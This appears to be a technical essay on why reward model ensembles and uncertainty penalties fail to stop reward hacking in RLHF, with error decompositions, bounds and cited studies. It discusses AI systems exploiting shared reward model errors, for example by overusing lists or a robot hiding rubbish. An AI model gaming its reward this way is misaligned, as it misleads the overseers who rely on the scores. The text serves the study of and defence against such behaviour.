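Fine-tuning keeps reward models close to the pretrained model they share, so they tend to make similar mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* measured the effect by choosing the best of 64 summaries with one 3-billion-parameter reward model and scoring the winners with others. The winners scored 2.21 points above an average summary under the selecting model, 1.96 under models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 under models from different runs. Models that shared the selecting model's pretraining run therefore reproduced more of its overestimate.

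More preference data may not remove such similarities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that differences in values between families of language models persisted through preference training, even when the researchers varied the source and amount of data. Building an ensemble from several families might therefore add more diversity than changing the seed, since the five T5 models had the same architecture and were trained on the same text.

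As the section on deep ensembles described, models from different families still share errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that they share more errors as they become more capable. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. These are legal questions rather than reward scores, and the vote included weaker models, but reward models built from such systems could easily inherit the same errors.

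### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each reward model's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. For J members whose own errors are independent,

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected variance between members = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding models to the ensemble shrinks only the second term of the first equation, and c doesn't appear in the second equation. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared with the other models. The mean of five models then has an error variance of 0.6, and the mean of a hundred has 0.505. Afrin and Shihab prove that when an optimiser picks the best of K answers, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), where v bounds the variance of the mean's error in a suitable sense. If the errors are Gaussian, v can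 be the variance itself, and for K = 1,000 the bound is 3.7 with one model, 2.9 with five and 2.6 with a hundred.

Taking the minimum doesn't help either, because the minimum of c + u₁, …, c + u₅ is c plus the smallest of the u's. If every reward model scores lists 2 points too high, the lowest score is also 2 points too high. The minimum can even be worse than the mean. If the models disagree about equally on every answer, the minimum of five scores is lower than the mean by the same amount on average for every answer, but its random variance is more than twice as large, so it ranks answers less reliably. This may explain why the mean beat the minimum in the table above. Pessimism helps only if the models disagree more on the answers that the ensemble overrates.

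Scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share, whatever formula is used to combine them. If every model overrates lists by 2 points, the scores are the same as if lists were 2 points better and the models were right. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so a developer also needs an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the errors.

### The assumption behind the penalty

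Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states such an assumption openly. The proposed agent gives less weight to a reward when its value networks disagree or when annotators' ratings vary. In simple grid worlds, this reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6%. The argument for it assumes that

E|learned reward − true reward| ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

where σ_m is the disagreement between the networks, σ_h is the spread of the annotators' ratings, and f increases with both.

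This inequality always holds if f(0, 0) is large enough. It justifies trusting a reward only if f(0, 0) is small, so that the reward is nearly right whenever the networks and annotators all agree. Singha gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides rubbish instead of disposing of it. If every annotator sees a tidy room and gives it top marks, and the networks have trained on many such rooms, both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero but the reward is still wrong. Singha's definitions allow for this because they treat the annotators' ratings as noisy samples of the learned reward. More ratings would determine that reward more precisely without bringing it closer to the true one.

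Even when the assumption holds, it can fail to protect the agent, because it concerns average error. In the thousand-option example, every option has the same uncertainty and an average absolute error of 0.8, but the option with the highest score is overrated by 2.3 on average. A penalty based on uncertainty would lower all thousand scores equally, so the agent would still pick the same option.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derive a bound of this kind instead of assuming one. With high probability,

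|true reward − learned reward| ≤ b√(eᵀM⁻¹e) + constant

Here e is the list of features in the reward model's last layer for the answer, M summarises the features of all the training answers, and b depends on the data and the required confidence. The square root is small for familiar features and large for unfamiliar ones, much like the uncertainty of the Bayesian linear head in the last section. Zhang and colleagues use the bound to find the single reward function within it that is worst for the whole set of answers, which is less pessimistic than assuming the worst about each answer separately. Suppose code formatting may be worth anything from −1 to +1, and a model adds code to one answer and removes it from another. If the worst is assumed about each answer separately, the model loses a point on both. If one reward function has to apply to both answers, the two changes cancel because code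 has the same value in each.

The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. If annotators consistently prefer answers that sound confident, the theorem's "true reward" includes that preference. The constant is the same for familiar and unfamiliar answers, so Zhang and colleagues drop it when they compare uncertainties, and their method does not penalise any error it covers.

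A penalty of this kind should catch some of the tricks that ensembles missed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) similarly penalises answers whose features lie far from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning. A summary twice as long as usual would probably lie far away, even if every reward model scored it highly. Lists are harder to catch because about 8% of the answers in the preference data were already lists. A single list therefore looks familiar, and only the rise to 50% across many answers is unusual.

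A developer could detect the remaining tricks by checking optimised answers against something other than the reward models, such as tests that code must pass or new human judgements. Afrin and Shihab recommend two such measures from different sources, because random errors in a single measure look exactly like an error that all the reward models share.
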